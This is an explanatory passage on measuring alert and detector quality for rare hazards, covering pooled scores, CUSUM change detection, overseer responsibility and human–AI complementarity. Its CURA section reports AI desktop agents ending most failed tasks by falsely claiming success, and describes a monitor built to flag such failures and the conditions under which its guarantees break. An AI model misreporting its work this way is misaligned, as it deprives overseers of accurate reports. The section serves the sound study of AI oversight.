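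Meteorologists have found this problem in many scores besides mutual information. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where the weather is unpredictable, so the best possible forecast is a random draw from each island's usual temperatures. One island is warmer than the other, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored the forecasts for both islands together. Three standard scores, including one based on the area under the ROC curve, should have been zero but rose as the difference between the islands grew. With a large enough difference, the random forecasts looked nearly perfect. This inflation also makes it harder to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one, since it raises both their scores.

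In a second simulation, forecasts were worthless on the first island and good on the second, and pooling gave the second island too much weight. As the event's frequency on the second island rose from 3% to 26% of days, the pooled score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, close to that island's own score of 0.53. By then, nearly all of the hits came from the second island.

They found a similar effect in 25 winters of real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from both. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often heavy rain fell and took the weighted average of the groups' scores.

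Hamill and Juras recommend scoring groups with similar base rates separately, or redefining the event to be equally common everywhere, for example as rain in the top tenth of local records. They also suggest checking that a forecast with no information beyond the local base rate scores zero. That check is easy to run and would have exposed the detector that fired throughout the second period.

Each group needs enough hazards of its own, which limits how finely the data can be split. The upward bias in the plug-in estimate of mutual information also grows in proportion to the number of groups, so twelve monthly tables have about twelve times the bias of one annual table. In the rain study, using more than six groups changed the score very little, which suggests that a few well-chosen groups are often enough.

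### Information per event

Seismologists divide a region into cells of space and time and forecast the chance of an earthquake in each, but the cell size is arbitrary. Halving it doubles the number of quiet cells and roughly halves the information per cell, even if the forecast is just as good.

Earthquake forecasters add up the logarithmic score over all forecast cells for their model and for a simpler reference model, then divide the difference by the number of earthquakes that occurred. The result is the information gain per earthquake. For an alert, the equivalent is the mutual information per case divided by the base rate.

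The running example's detector provides 0.00546 / 0.001, or about 5.5 bits per hazard. This figure hardly changes when hazards become rarer. It is still 5.5 bits at 1 in 100,000, where the information per case is a hundred times smaller. The limiting value is the numerator of the earlier approximation for C_ID, a relative entropy that depends only on the error rates:

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.99) = 5.51 bits

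The figure falls when hazards are more common, to 5.1 bits at 1 in 100 and 3.5 bits at 1 in 10, because an alert provides less information when the hazard is less surprising.

Information per hazard is therefore a good way to compare a detector's performance across years as a rare hazard becomes more or less frequent, but it is a poor measure of the overseer's workload. At a hazard rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector still provides 5.5 bits per hazard while raising more than a thousand false alerts for each true one.

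The choice of reference model matters as much as the division. A large earthquake raises the chance of others nearby for weeks or months. A warning that switches on after every large earthquake therefore gains substantially over a reference that assumes a constant rate, but it may gain nothing over one that already includes aftershocks. Similarly, the detector that fired throughout the dangerous period gains almost 1 bit per hazard (0.048 / 0.0505) over a constant base rate and zero over a reference that uses each period's own rate.

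Large earthquakes are so rare that a test may include only a handful, and a single one in a cell with a very low forecast can change the average considerably. Evaluations of alerts for rare hazards are uncertain for the same reason.

### Detecting a change as it happens

Conditional scores require knowing when one period ended and the next began. Sequential change detection is used when this is unknown. It processes observations one at a time and raises an alarm when they no longer fit the old pattern. A more sensitive alarm detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms.

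The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain it through the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is after the change than before it. CUSUM adds up these ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

new total = max(0, old total + log(probability after / probability before))

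The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. The total stays near zero before the change, because the ratios are negative on average, and climbs afterward, because they are positive on average.

Suppose a detector normally flags 1% of cases and the overseer wants to know promptly if this rises to 5%. In natural logarithms, each alert adds log(0.05 / 0.01) = 1.61 to the running total, and each silence subtracts 0.041, since log(0.95 / 0.99) = −0.041. Starting from 0, one alert raises the total to 1.61, and twenty silences then lower it to 0.78. Another alert raises it to 2.39, and forty more silences lower it to 0.74. About 39 silences cancel one alert, so the total falls back between occasional alerts but grows when alerts cluster.

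A simpler method, the Shewhart chart, judges each observation by itself. With yes-or-no alerts, it would have to treat every alert as a sign of change, causing a false alarm about once in 100 cases. Xie and colleagues attribute CUSUM's advantage to its use of past observations, and the advantage is largest when the change is small.

### Lorden's bound on the delay

Two numbers describe a change detector: the average number of cases between false alarms when nothing has changed, called the average run length, and the average delay between a change and the alarm. In 1971, Gary Lorden defined the delay precisely by assuming that the change comes at the worst moment, after the worst possible sequence of observations. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits him with the first worst-case theory of change detection.

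Lorden proved that when false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about

log(average run length) / relative entropy

where the relative entropy compares the observations after the change with those before it. CUSUM achieves this. According to *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020), Moustakides in 1986 and Ritov in 1990 showed that CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's criterion.

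After the change, each case adds the relative entropy to the total on average, so the delay is the threshold divided by the relative entropy. The threshold depends on the tolerable rate of false alarms. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024), summarizing Lorden's result, notes that setting the threshold to the logarithm of the desired run length guarantees that run length.

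When the alert rate rises from 1% to 5%, each case after the change provides an average of 0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 = 0.0413 natural units of evidence (the relative entropy), or 0.06 bits. If the overseer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 cases, the alarm needs ln(10,000) = 9.21 natural units, or 13.3 bits. The formula therefore gives a detection delay of 9.21 / 0.0413, or about 220 cases.

The formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare. At one false alarm per 10,000 cases, it overestimates how many cases are needed to detect the change. A threshold of 9.21 would actually produce a false alarm only once in several hundred thousand cases. A lower threshold that produces one per 10,000 would catch the change in roughly 110 cases. The table compares the formula with this closer estimate for three sizes of change.

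| Alert rate rises from 1% to | Relative entropy, bits per case | Delay from the formula | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.006 | 2,350 cases | 670 cases |
| 5% | 0.06 | 220 cases | 110 cases |
| 10% | 0.21 | 64 cases | 39 cases |

The detection delay depends much more on the size of the change than on the tolerance for false alarms. By the formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds 56 cases to the delay in detecting a rise to 5%, while a rise to only 2% takes more than ten times as long to detect as a rise to 5%.

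CUSUM also needs a guess at the new alert rate, and a bad guess can make it miss a real change. If it is designed to detect a rise from 1% to 5%, its running total trends upward only when the true rate exceeds 2.5%. If the rate doubles to 2%, the total still trends downward, and CUSUM will raise an alarm only by chance. An overseer who wants to catch small changes can design for them, or run several versions at once and accept more false alarms.

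Overseers can detect a change in the base rate much sooner if they check alerts. If the base rate in the running example rises tenfold, the alert rate rises only from 1.1% to 1.9%, and a CUSUM that counts all alerts takes about 900 cases to respond. The rate of confirmed hits rises from 0.09% to 0.9%, and a CUSUM that counts only those takes fewer than 300. Counting confirmed hits requires the overseer to check alerts, at least roughly, as they arrive.

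Neither version helps much when a hazard changes its form. If the detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, the rate of confirmed hits falls from 0.09% to 0.05%. The relative entropy is then about 0.0001 natural units per case, about 1/400 of the value for the rise from 1% to 5%.

These calculations assume independent cases. The Illinois database break-in alone produced 1,101 alerts, and a CUSUM that treated each as independent evidence would signal a surge after the first few. To detect a lasting change, it is better to count incidents than alerts.

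### Alarms for computer-use agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to AI agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and failed 71. It ended 64 of the failed tasks by claiming success, so its own reports were a poor warning of failure.

CURA tracks six signals at each step, including how much text the agent produces, how often it returns to the same screen and how often its reasoning contains phrases such as "not working". CURA compares each signal with its usual value in successful runs, adds up the deviations and feeds the sum, minus 0.5, into a CUSUM. Lorden's guarantees don't apply because the sum is not a log-likelihood ratio, so the researchers used held-out successful runs to set a threshold at which, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of successful runs would raise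 an alarm.

At that setting, CURA flagged 42.3% of the failures (30 runs) and 6.6% of the successful runs (19 runs), a precision of 61%. Half of the alarms on failed runs came at least 31 steps before the end, early enough for someone to step in. The alarm provides about 0.10 bits of information per run about whether the agent will fail, which is 14% of the uncertainty (the uncertainty coefficient). Allowing 20% false alarms raises the share of failures caught to 61%, but raises the uncertainty coefficient only to 15%.

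The share of failures CURA caught varied widely between tasks. It caught 61% on tasks that involved several applications, 22% on browser tasks and none on tasks with the media player or with documents. Failures on media player and document tasks tend to end quickly and look normal. Someone who uses the agent mainly for documents should not expect CURA to catch the pooled 42% of failures, although these rates come from a small number of failures in each group.

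The researchers then applied the same monitor to runs in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, planned the work. The area under the ROC curve was 0.717, compared with 0.828 for the original agent, and the false alarm rate tripled at the old threshold. If the share of failures caught and the base rate stayed the same, this would cut precision from 61% to about 34%. The stronger planner probably ran mostly on tasks that the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may explain part of the decline.

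Kumar and colleagues conclude that each new regime needs its own threshold. An overseer can set one using only successful runs, but under Gao's rule a 10% limit requires at least 29 of them. Until those runs are collected, the overseer has no guaranteed alarm for the new agent.

They also found that risk scores from different regimes should not be ranked together. In one analysis, they set aside the riskiest 20% of final results and measured what share of the rest were correct. Ranking all runs by raw score gave 94.8%. Separating runs that had gone to the stronger model from those that had not, and ranking by score only within each group, gave 100%. They chose this ordering on the same data they scored it on, so the 100% is probably optimistic, but the direction of the difference fits what happens when evaluators pool periods with different base rates.

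Different agents can also fail in different ways. On the same tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, failed mainly by repeating itself until it ran out of steps. The stronger agent rarely did this. It worked longer on the tasks it would fail and then declared them finished. Adding signals about unexpected screen changes raised the area under the curve from 0.803 to 0.828 for the stronger agent. For the weaker one, the full set of signals scored 0.768, worse than the 0.784 from run length alone.

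CURA's guarantee holds under only one of the three kinds of change. It depends only on successful runs, so it still holds if failures take a new form, but it fails if successful runs begin to look different, as they did with the new planner. It also doesn't cover the share of failures the monitor catches, so a new kind of failure could go unnoticed while the false alarm rate stayed as intended.

### Testing whether the information itself has changed

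CUSUM can raise an alarm because the observations have changed, even when the detector is as informative as before. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, propose testing instead for a change in the mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs. They estimate it from the first n observations and again after m more, and call the difference the surprise. Their baseline allows the data to drift as long as the mutual information stays constant.

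The test is two-sided. A rise above the expected range suggests that the inputs have become more varied, that the outputs have become less noisy, or that something new has appeared. A fall below it suggests repetitive inputs or more noise. To decide among these explanations, the researchers calculate which entropy changed most.

One test of the method used a simple rule in which the output is the last digit of the input. The first 100 observations used numbers up to 30, and later ones used numbers from 30 to 100. The rule stayed the same, and the new measure stayed within its limits. It fell below them when the same observation arrived 100 times in a row or when random digits replaced the outputs. Two older measures of surprise, which mostly respond to how unusual each observation is, fluctuated without a clear pattern.

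Another simulation used ten mobile sensors to map pollution while new sources kept appearing. Using the measure to adjust where the sensors sampled and which old data to keep cut the average error by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method. When the data seemed to come from a new process, the software ran two versions, one with the old data and one with the new, until one of them proved inconsistent. A common alternative, discarding all old data whenever predictions fit badly, made the errors 3 to 37 times larger than those of the unadjusted methods. Someone who must replace a detector's threshold after a suspected change could likewise keep the old one running alongside the new one for a while.

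The test itself does not transfer to alerts on rare hazards. Its limits assume far more possible inputs and outputs than observations, but an alert has only two possible values. The limits are also too wide. With 100,000 past cases, 1,000 new ones and the researchers' usual 90% confidence, the margin on either side is about 0.013 bits. The total uncertainty about the running example's hazard is 0.011 bits, so the detector could stop working completely without triggering the test. Constant mutual information would also be the wrong baseline for a hazard whose frequency varies, because mutual information changes with the base rate even when the detector does not. It would be better to track the conditional information within each period or the information per hazard.

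### Decisions that change over time

The overseer's behaviour also changes over time, so comparing alerts with actions raises the pooling problem again. Suppose a detector fires on every case in alternate weeks and on none in the others, and the overseer investigates cases on the same schedule. Pooled across weeks, the mutual information between alert and action is 1 bit, the maximum, even though the overseer may be following a timetable rather than responding to the alerts.

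Transfer entropy tries to remove such coincidences. It is the conditional mutual information between the alerts so far and the overseer's next action, given the overseer's past actions:

transfer entropy = I(next action; past alerts | past actions)

In this example, transfer entropy is close to zero because yesterday's action already predicts today's. It would be just as low if the overseer were obeying every alert, since the alerts are as predictable as the actions. A low transfer entropy therefore does not prove that alerts have little influence. Shao, Logothetis and Besserve found in *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* that transfer entropy also has limitations for brief bursts of brain activity, and proposed a different measure of causal strength for them.

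*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) also uses causation strength, a measure of how strongly one variable drives another, to study people who make decisions with an automated aid while conditions change. The earlier model in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) assumes that the statistics of the whole system stay constant.

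Saad and Meyer applied their model to a task in which a person repeatedly sorts cases into two categories. The aid had a large influence only if it was good at telling the categories apart, and even a very good aid was unlikely to sway a person who was also good at it. The aid's influence therefore depends on the person's own ability, which can decline with fatigue. They call this effect a "Responsibility Cliff". The overseer's share of a decision can change within a single work shift, even if the hazard and the detector stay the same.

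## How much of an alert reaches the overseer's decision

Evaluators can calculate the mutual information between an overseer's decisions and the hazard, as they would for a detector's alerts. The confusion matrix then counts the cases the overseer acts on instead of the cases the detector flags. Comparing the mutual information for alerts with that for decisions shows how much information is retained between the alert and the decision.

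### The data processing inequality

Consider an overseer who knows nothing about a case except whether the detector raised an alert. Other things may affect the decision, such as mood, workload or a coin toss, but none of them has any connection with the hazard. In that situation

I(hazard; decision) ≤ I(hazard; alert)

This is the data processing inequality, and it follows from the chain rule. The information that the alert and the decision together provide about the hazard splits in two ways:

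I(hazard; alert) + I(hazard; decision | alert) = I(hazard; decision) + I(hazard; alert | decision)

The term I(hazard; decision | alert) is zero because someone who has seen the alert learns nothing more about the hazard from the decision. The term I(hazard; alert | decision) cannot be negative, and it measures the information about the hazard that is lost between the alert and the decision. Deliberating longer over the same alert cannot add information about the hazard.

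If the overseer in the running example tosses a coin after each alert and acts only on heads, they act on 45% of hazards and 0.5% of harmless cases. The decisions carry 0.0024 bits of information per case about the hazard, 44% of the 0.0055 bits in the alerts. More than half is lost because ignored alerts are grouped with cases that raised no alert, which makes inaction a less reliable sign of safety.

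An overseer can be right to discard the information in an alert. In the running example, alerts are not worth acting on when the cost ratio is below 11.1. The decisions with the lowest cost then ignore every alert and carry zero bits of information about the hazard.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, state a version of the limit in terms of expected loss. Like DeGroot, they define the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve with it, so no decision rule can achieve a larger one.

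### What the alert adds to what the overseer knows

Most overseers have some information of their own. A radiologist sees the scan as well as the flag, and a network analyst may know that a colleague is running backups tonight. Their decisions can hold more information than the alert, and the limit becomes

I(hazard; decision) ≤ I(hazard; own information) + I(hazard; alert | own information)

The last term is what the alert contributes. It is the conditional mutual information from the previous section, conditioned on the overseer's own information instead of the period.

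A detector's standalone score can be a poor guide to how much it contributes to the overseer's decision. Suppose an overseer skims 100,000 cases, 100 of them hazardous, and notices 80 of the hazards but also suspects 999 harmless cases. One detector relies on the same evidence and flags exactly the same cases. A second, specialist detector catches 15 of the 20 hazards the overseer overlooks and none of the other 80. It also flags 1% of harmless cases, independently of which ones the overseer suspects.

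| | Copying detector | Specialist detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Uncertainty coefficient by itself | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Bits per 100,000 cases by itself | 455 | 40 |
| Bits per 100,000 cases added to the overseer's own | 0 | 84 |

The copying detector is useless to this overseer, even though any benchmark would rank it far ahead of the specialist. The specialist is twice as valuable to this overseer as to someone who knows nothing about the cases, because it detects 75% of the hazards the overseer has not already suspected. If the overseer investigates every case that they or the specialist flags, they find 95 hazards instead of 80 but also investigate 989 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a hazard is more than about 66 times as bad as a false alarm.

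Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio between the value a signal adds and the value it has alone can be any number from zero upwards. In their medical example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, independently of each other. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5% if the other result is unknown, or to about 2% if the other check found nothing. Two flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither flag has any value alone, but for every 100 patients with the disease, the two together identify 49 and raise about 10 false alarms.

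Radpour (*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, 2026) uses this reasoning against a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers judged AI models unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and a weak AI notices 60%, only 8% go unnoticed by both. If a tired researcher on a night shift notices 50%, adding an AI that notices 70% reduces the share of undetected hazards from 50% to 15%.

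These projections depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. The joint miss rate could be anywhere from 20%, if the weak AI notices only hazards that the researcher also notices, to zero, if it notices everything the researcher overlooks. The result also depends on how the researcher responds to the AI. A researcher who heeds only half of the useful warnings misses 14% of hazards, and one who relaxes because the AI is watching, and now notices only 50% of hazards, is back at 20%. The calculation leaves out false alarms, so an AI that flagged everything would look perfect.

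In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a decision maker who is unsure how good the AI's information is compared with their own. They find that a key factor is how the AI's errors correlate with the person's. If the correlation is negative, so that the errors tend to offset each other, some strategies guarantee an improvement despite this uncertainty.

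An evaluator can also check whether people have relevant information that the AI lacks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether human predictions are related to outcomes among cases with the same recorded features. If they are, the people may be using information that the model's inputs leave out.

### Counting the same evidence twice

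A redundant alert can mislead an overseer who treats it as independent evidence. For example, the overseer with the copying detector may suspect a case and then see that the detector has flagged it too. Treating the suspicion and the flag as independent signs gives an 86% probability that the case is hazardous. The correct probability is 7.4%, the same as before the alert, because the detector reacted to the same evidence as the overseer.

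Amin and colleagues model what they call correlation neglect. The person and the AI each estimate a number by averaging some of the clues in a common pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. An estimate's precision is 1 divided by its variance and grows with the number of clues. The person knows both precisions but treats the estimates as independent, even when they share clues.

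Their formulas imply that seeing the AI's estimate makes the person's own estimate worse if

AI's precision < (2 × overlap − 1) × (precision of the prior + person's precision)

So the AI's help never becomes harmful if at most half of its clues are redundant. The next table uses an overlap of 75%, a prior precision of 1 and a personal precision of 3, which puts the limit at 2.

| | Average squared error |
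|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.250 |
| With a weak AI (precision 1), used perfectly | 0.245 |
| With a weak AI, evidence counted twice | 0.260 |
| With a stronger AI (precision 3), used perfectly | 0.226 |
| With a stronger AI, evidence counted twice | 0.235 |

The weak AI is informative, but its presence still raises the error. By Blackwell's theorem, this cannot happen to someone who uses the signal as well as possible. For squared error and log loss, the researchers prove that the actual gain from an AI equals the value it could add minus a penalty for how the person uses it.

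They also argue that overlap hardly changes as AI models improve, because a better model draws more clues from the same pool and about the same share of them are redundant. If people do not learn to use AI better, an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a person who counts evidence twice. Both results depend on the pool staying the same, since a new sensor or a change in what the person looks at changes the overlap.

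### The responsibility model

If the alert is much better than the overseer's own judgment, a sensible overseer will mostly follow it, and it becomes unclear what the person contributes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* measures this with entropy. For an overseer who receives alerts and makes the final decision,

responsibility = H(action | alert) / H(action)

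The model measures the overseer's share in a decision as the uncertainty about their action that remains once the alert is known, divided by the total uncertainty about their action. This ratio equals 1 minus the uncertainty coefficient of the action given the alert. It is 0 if the alert completely determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated. The main example is a weapon system that selects targets and needs a person's approval before it fires. The model implies that rules requiring a human in the loop guarantee little, since the person's share can be close to zero even when they make the final decision.

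To predict the ratio, the model assumes a rational person who knows the detector's error rates, weighs errors as its designers do and has evidence independent of the detector's. It also assumes that the system is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its probabilities stay constant and a long enough record reveals them. Someone who obeys every alert in the morning and ignores every alert in the afternoon breaks the assumption of constant probabilities. In the running example, that person's responsibility is zero in the morning but 22% over the whole day. The model's developers advise caution in such cases and recommend checking how much the result changes when the inputs do.

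The overseer who tosses a coin after every alert also has a responsibility of 22%, and one who ignores the alerts and picks cases at random has 100%. Responsibility measures how far the actions depart from the alerts, whether or not the departures improve the decisions. An evaluator therefore also needs the mutual information between action and hazard.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their model in the laboratory. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged whether factory items were defective from the length of a rectangle. Of the items, 40% were defective. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two systems.

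d′ measures how well a system or person can tell defective items from good ones. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for defective items and the average for good ones. The accurate system, with a d′ of 2.3, caught 87% of defects and flagged 13% of good items. The inaccurate one, with a d′ of 1, caught 69% and flagged 31%. The researchers set the students' own ability to the same two levels by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped.

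| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Best possible joint d′ | Achieved joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The students who were bad at the task relied far too little on the accurate system. With its help they reached a d′ of 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to simply copy the light. The light still helped them a great deal. With the best choice of cut-off, a d′ of 2.3 gives about 70 points per 100 items, a d′ of 2.0 gives about 62, and an unaided student's d′ of 1 gives about 26.

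Thirty more students, all with a d′ of 1, then used two accurate systems with different thresholds. One had the threshold from the first experiment, and measured responsibility was again far above the prediction, at 43% rather than 12%. The other rarely missed a defect but flagged 65% of good items, so only 51% of its red lights were correct, compared with 99% of its green lights. The model predicts a responsibility of 73% for this second system, because people should rely more on themselves when a system's threshold gives errors such different weights from their own. The students' measured responsibility was 85%.

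With this system, participants erred almost entirely in how they responded to the green light, which meant no alert. After a red light, they judged the rectangle nearly as they should. After a green light, they should have rejected a rectangle only if it looked 4.6 standard deviations longer than the midpoint between the two groups, but they rejected it at 0.6. Douer and Meyer call the response to alerts compliance and the response to their absence reliance, and people can get one wrong without the other.

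Predicted and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, but correlation doesn't measure bias, which was 34 percentage points in the case that matters most, a weak overseer with a strong detector. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* reports a further experiment with pairs, in which the person using the system behaved as the model predicts. The students were also told after every item whether they were right. Overseers of rare hazards seldom get such feedback, so their reliance could be further off in either direction.

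### When obedience depends on the threshold

Compliance can also fall because too many alerts are false. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) prices a villager's lost hour at $10 and a sheep at $200, so sending six villagers to save three sheep has a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. By the standard rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, so as many as 90% of his cries could be false. In Aesop's fable, the villagers stopped responding when about 67% of his cries had been false.

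Their model adds a compliance rate q, the share of warnings that people act on. A warning goes out when the forecast probability is above a threshold w. If every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average cost as a share of the potential loss is

1/2 + q × c × (1 − w) − q × (1 − w²) / 2

where c is the cost-loss ratio. The 1/2 is the cost of never acting, the middle term is the cost of acting on warnings, and the last term is the loss that acting prevents. If q is constant, the cost is lowest at w = c, the standard rule.

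Roulston and Smith then let people's obedience rise with the threshold, in the simplest possible way, by setting q = w. When acting costs almost nothing, the saving is w(1 − w²)/2. Its slope is zero where 1 − 3w² = 0, so the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, although the standard rule would put it near zero. At the fable's cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the best threshold is 59%:

| Warning threshold | False warnings | Compliance | Saving, as a share of the potential loss |
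|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 0.041 |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 0.116 |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | 0.168 |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 0.077 |

Moving from the standard threshold to the best one quadruples the saving, but users who always obeyed the warnings would save 0.405 at the 10% threshold. The researchers note that Britain's Met Office used a 60% threshold for early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high by the standard rule, but imperfect compliance could justify it.

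The 58% comes from assumptions that do not fit rare hazards. If all forecast probabilities are equally common, the event happens half the time. A villager with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who ran out every time would lose 0.1 on average, against 0.33 for one who obeyed the best warnings as the model assumes. Roulston and Smith therefore also consider forecasts in which high probabilities are rarer, and replace q = w with q = w^λ, where a larger λ means less tolerance of false alarms.

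Raising the threshold helps most when events are common, acting costs little compared with the loss, and people are mildly intolerant of false alarms. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and a λ of about 0.2, the best threshold is 30% and cuts the expected cost by more than half. For rare events and very intolerant users, the gain is under 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain warnings and such forecasts hardly ever occur.

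The shape of the compliance curve is a guess, and Roulston and Smith call the real relationship poorly understood. People may copy their neighbours or remember only the last few warnings. Like Weijs and colleagues, Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should issue probabilities, because a plain warning relies on a hidden assumption about how the public treats false alarms.

The same idea applies to the running example if the overseer checks each alert with a probability equal to the detector's precision. At the current setting, the detector flags 90 hazards in 100,000 cases and the overseer checks 8.3% of alerts, so about 7 hazards get a response. On the curve from the section on costs, at a false positive rate of 0.15%, the detector flags only 57 hazards, but its precision is 28%, so about 16 get a response. The stricter threshold reduces the number of hazards flagged by about a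 third, but roughly doubles the number that get a response. Checking every alert at the original setting would find all 90 flagged hazards, but it would take 1,089 checks instead of about 90.

### Evidence on ignored alarms

*Alarm system management* (Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce, 2015) reviewed research on why clinicians disregard alarms. The factor most often linked to their response was informativeness, defined as the proportion of alarms that convey a specific event and the extent to which that event is a hazard. Informativeness was consistently between 1% and 20% across healthcare. The literature did not support the idea that the total number of alarms, which many hospitals try to reduce, directly influences response.

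That supports Roulston and Smith's premise that people respond to the share of warnings that come true. It also suggests that a hospital would gain little by halving its alarms at random, since the share of true alarms would stay the same.

Informativeness in this sense is close to precision and differs from information measured in bits. In the running example, the alerts have a precision of 8.3%, within the hospital range, and the detector has an uncertainty coefficient of 0.48. A detector that catches only 10 hazards in 100 and raises 111 false alarms has the same precision but a coefficient of 0.04. Clinicians who see only the alarms would find the two detectors equally trustworthy.

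Ignoring alarms in that range can also be reasonable. At a precision of 1%, responding is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a wasted check, and at 20%, only if it is more than 4 times as bad. A nurse may therefore be right to ignore a 1% alarm about a loose sensor, but not a 20% alarm about a stopped heart. An override rate alone doesn't show whether staff are discounting alarms sensibly or are fatigued.

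More precise alerts are possible. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built software that learned from past heart surgery patients which drugs and tests doctors usually order for a patient in a given condition, then flagged improbable orders and omissions. A panel of 15 critical care experts reviewed 222 alerts and judged between 25% and 66% worth raising, depending on the type of action and how unusual it was, with the highest share for the strongest outliers. The study did not test whether doctors on a ward would have responded. According to the paper's background section, hospitals often switch off alert rules because of false alarms, and staff may ignore the rules that remain.

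### A judge who could ignore the score

Randomised trials can measure how much a recommendation changes decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people who have been arrested must pay cash bail or can go free on a signed promise to return to court. A simple algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that a person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and decided another 943 without it.

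| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Went against a recommendation of cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Went against a recommendation of release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Went against the recommendation overall | 30.1% | 24.5% |

A recommendation of cash bail is the equivalent of an alert. The judge overrode almost half of these recommendations but would have disagreed with 57% of them without seeing them, so the recommendation changed the decision in a fairly small share of cases. The override rate alone could be mistaken for severe alarm fatigue. Overall, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

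The trial also shows a weakness in the responsibility ratio. Applied to these counts, it gives the judge 83% responsibility with the recommendation and 91% without it. The second figure should be 100%, because a recommendation the judge never saw cannot have influenced the decision. It is lower because the judge and the algorithm both consider the person's record and so tend to agree. The model assumes their evidence is independent, so the ratio counts this agreement as influence. Only the eight-point gap between the two groups reflects the recommendation's effect.

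The researchers could not directly measure whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe whether a person who had to pay bail would have offended if released outright. Random assignment solves this problem by making the share of people who would behave well if released the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge correctly releases more of these people in one group, that group must have an equal reduction in unnecessary bail. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in error rates between the groups from the released people alone. The same method would work for an overseer who isolates suspicious machines and so never learns what they would have done.

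The recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have behaved well. So the high override rate did no evident harm, and pressing the judge to comply would probably have made decisions worse.

### Measuring what AI predictions add

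Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a way to estimate how much an alert contributes, using records of past decisions. They train one model to predict the outcome from the person's decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the AI's output. They then choose the best action for each case under each model's prediction. The difference in average payoff between the two sets of actions is the complementary information value. With a logarithmic payoff, this value is the conditional mutual information from earlier in this section, with the person's decision used in place of their own information. Other payoffs can represent the consequences the overseer actually faces.

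An online experiment tested whether the measure predicts which AI helps people more. Each of 421 people in the United States estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers relabelled and rescaled two of the six facts about each house, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, so that people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four readable ones. The AIs' average errors were almost the same, 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first had a complementary value of 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the second.

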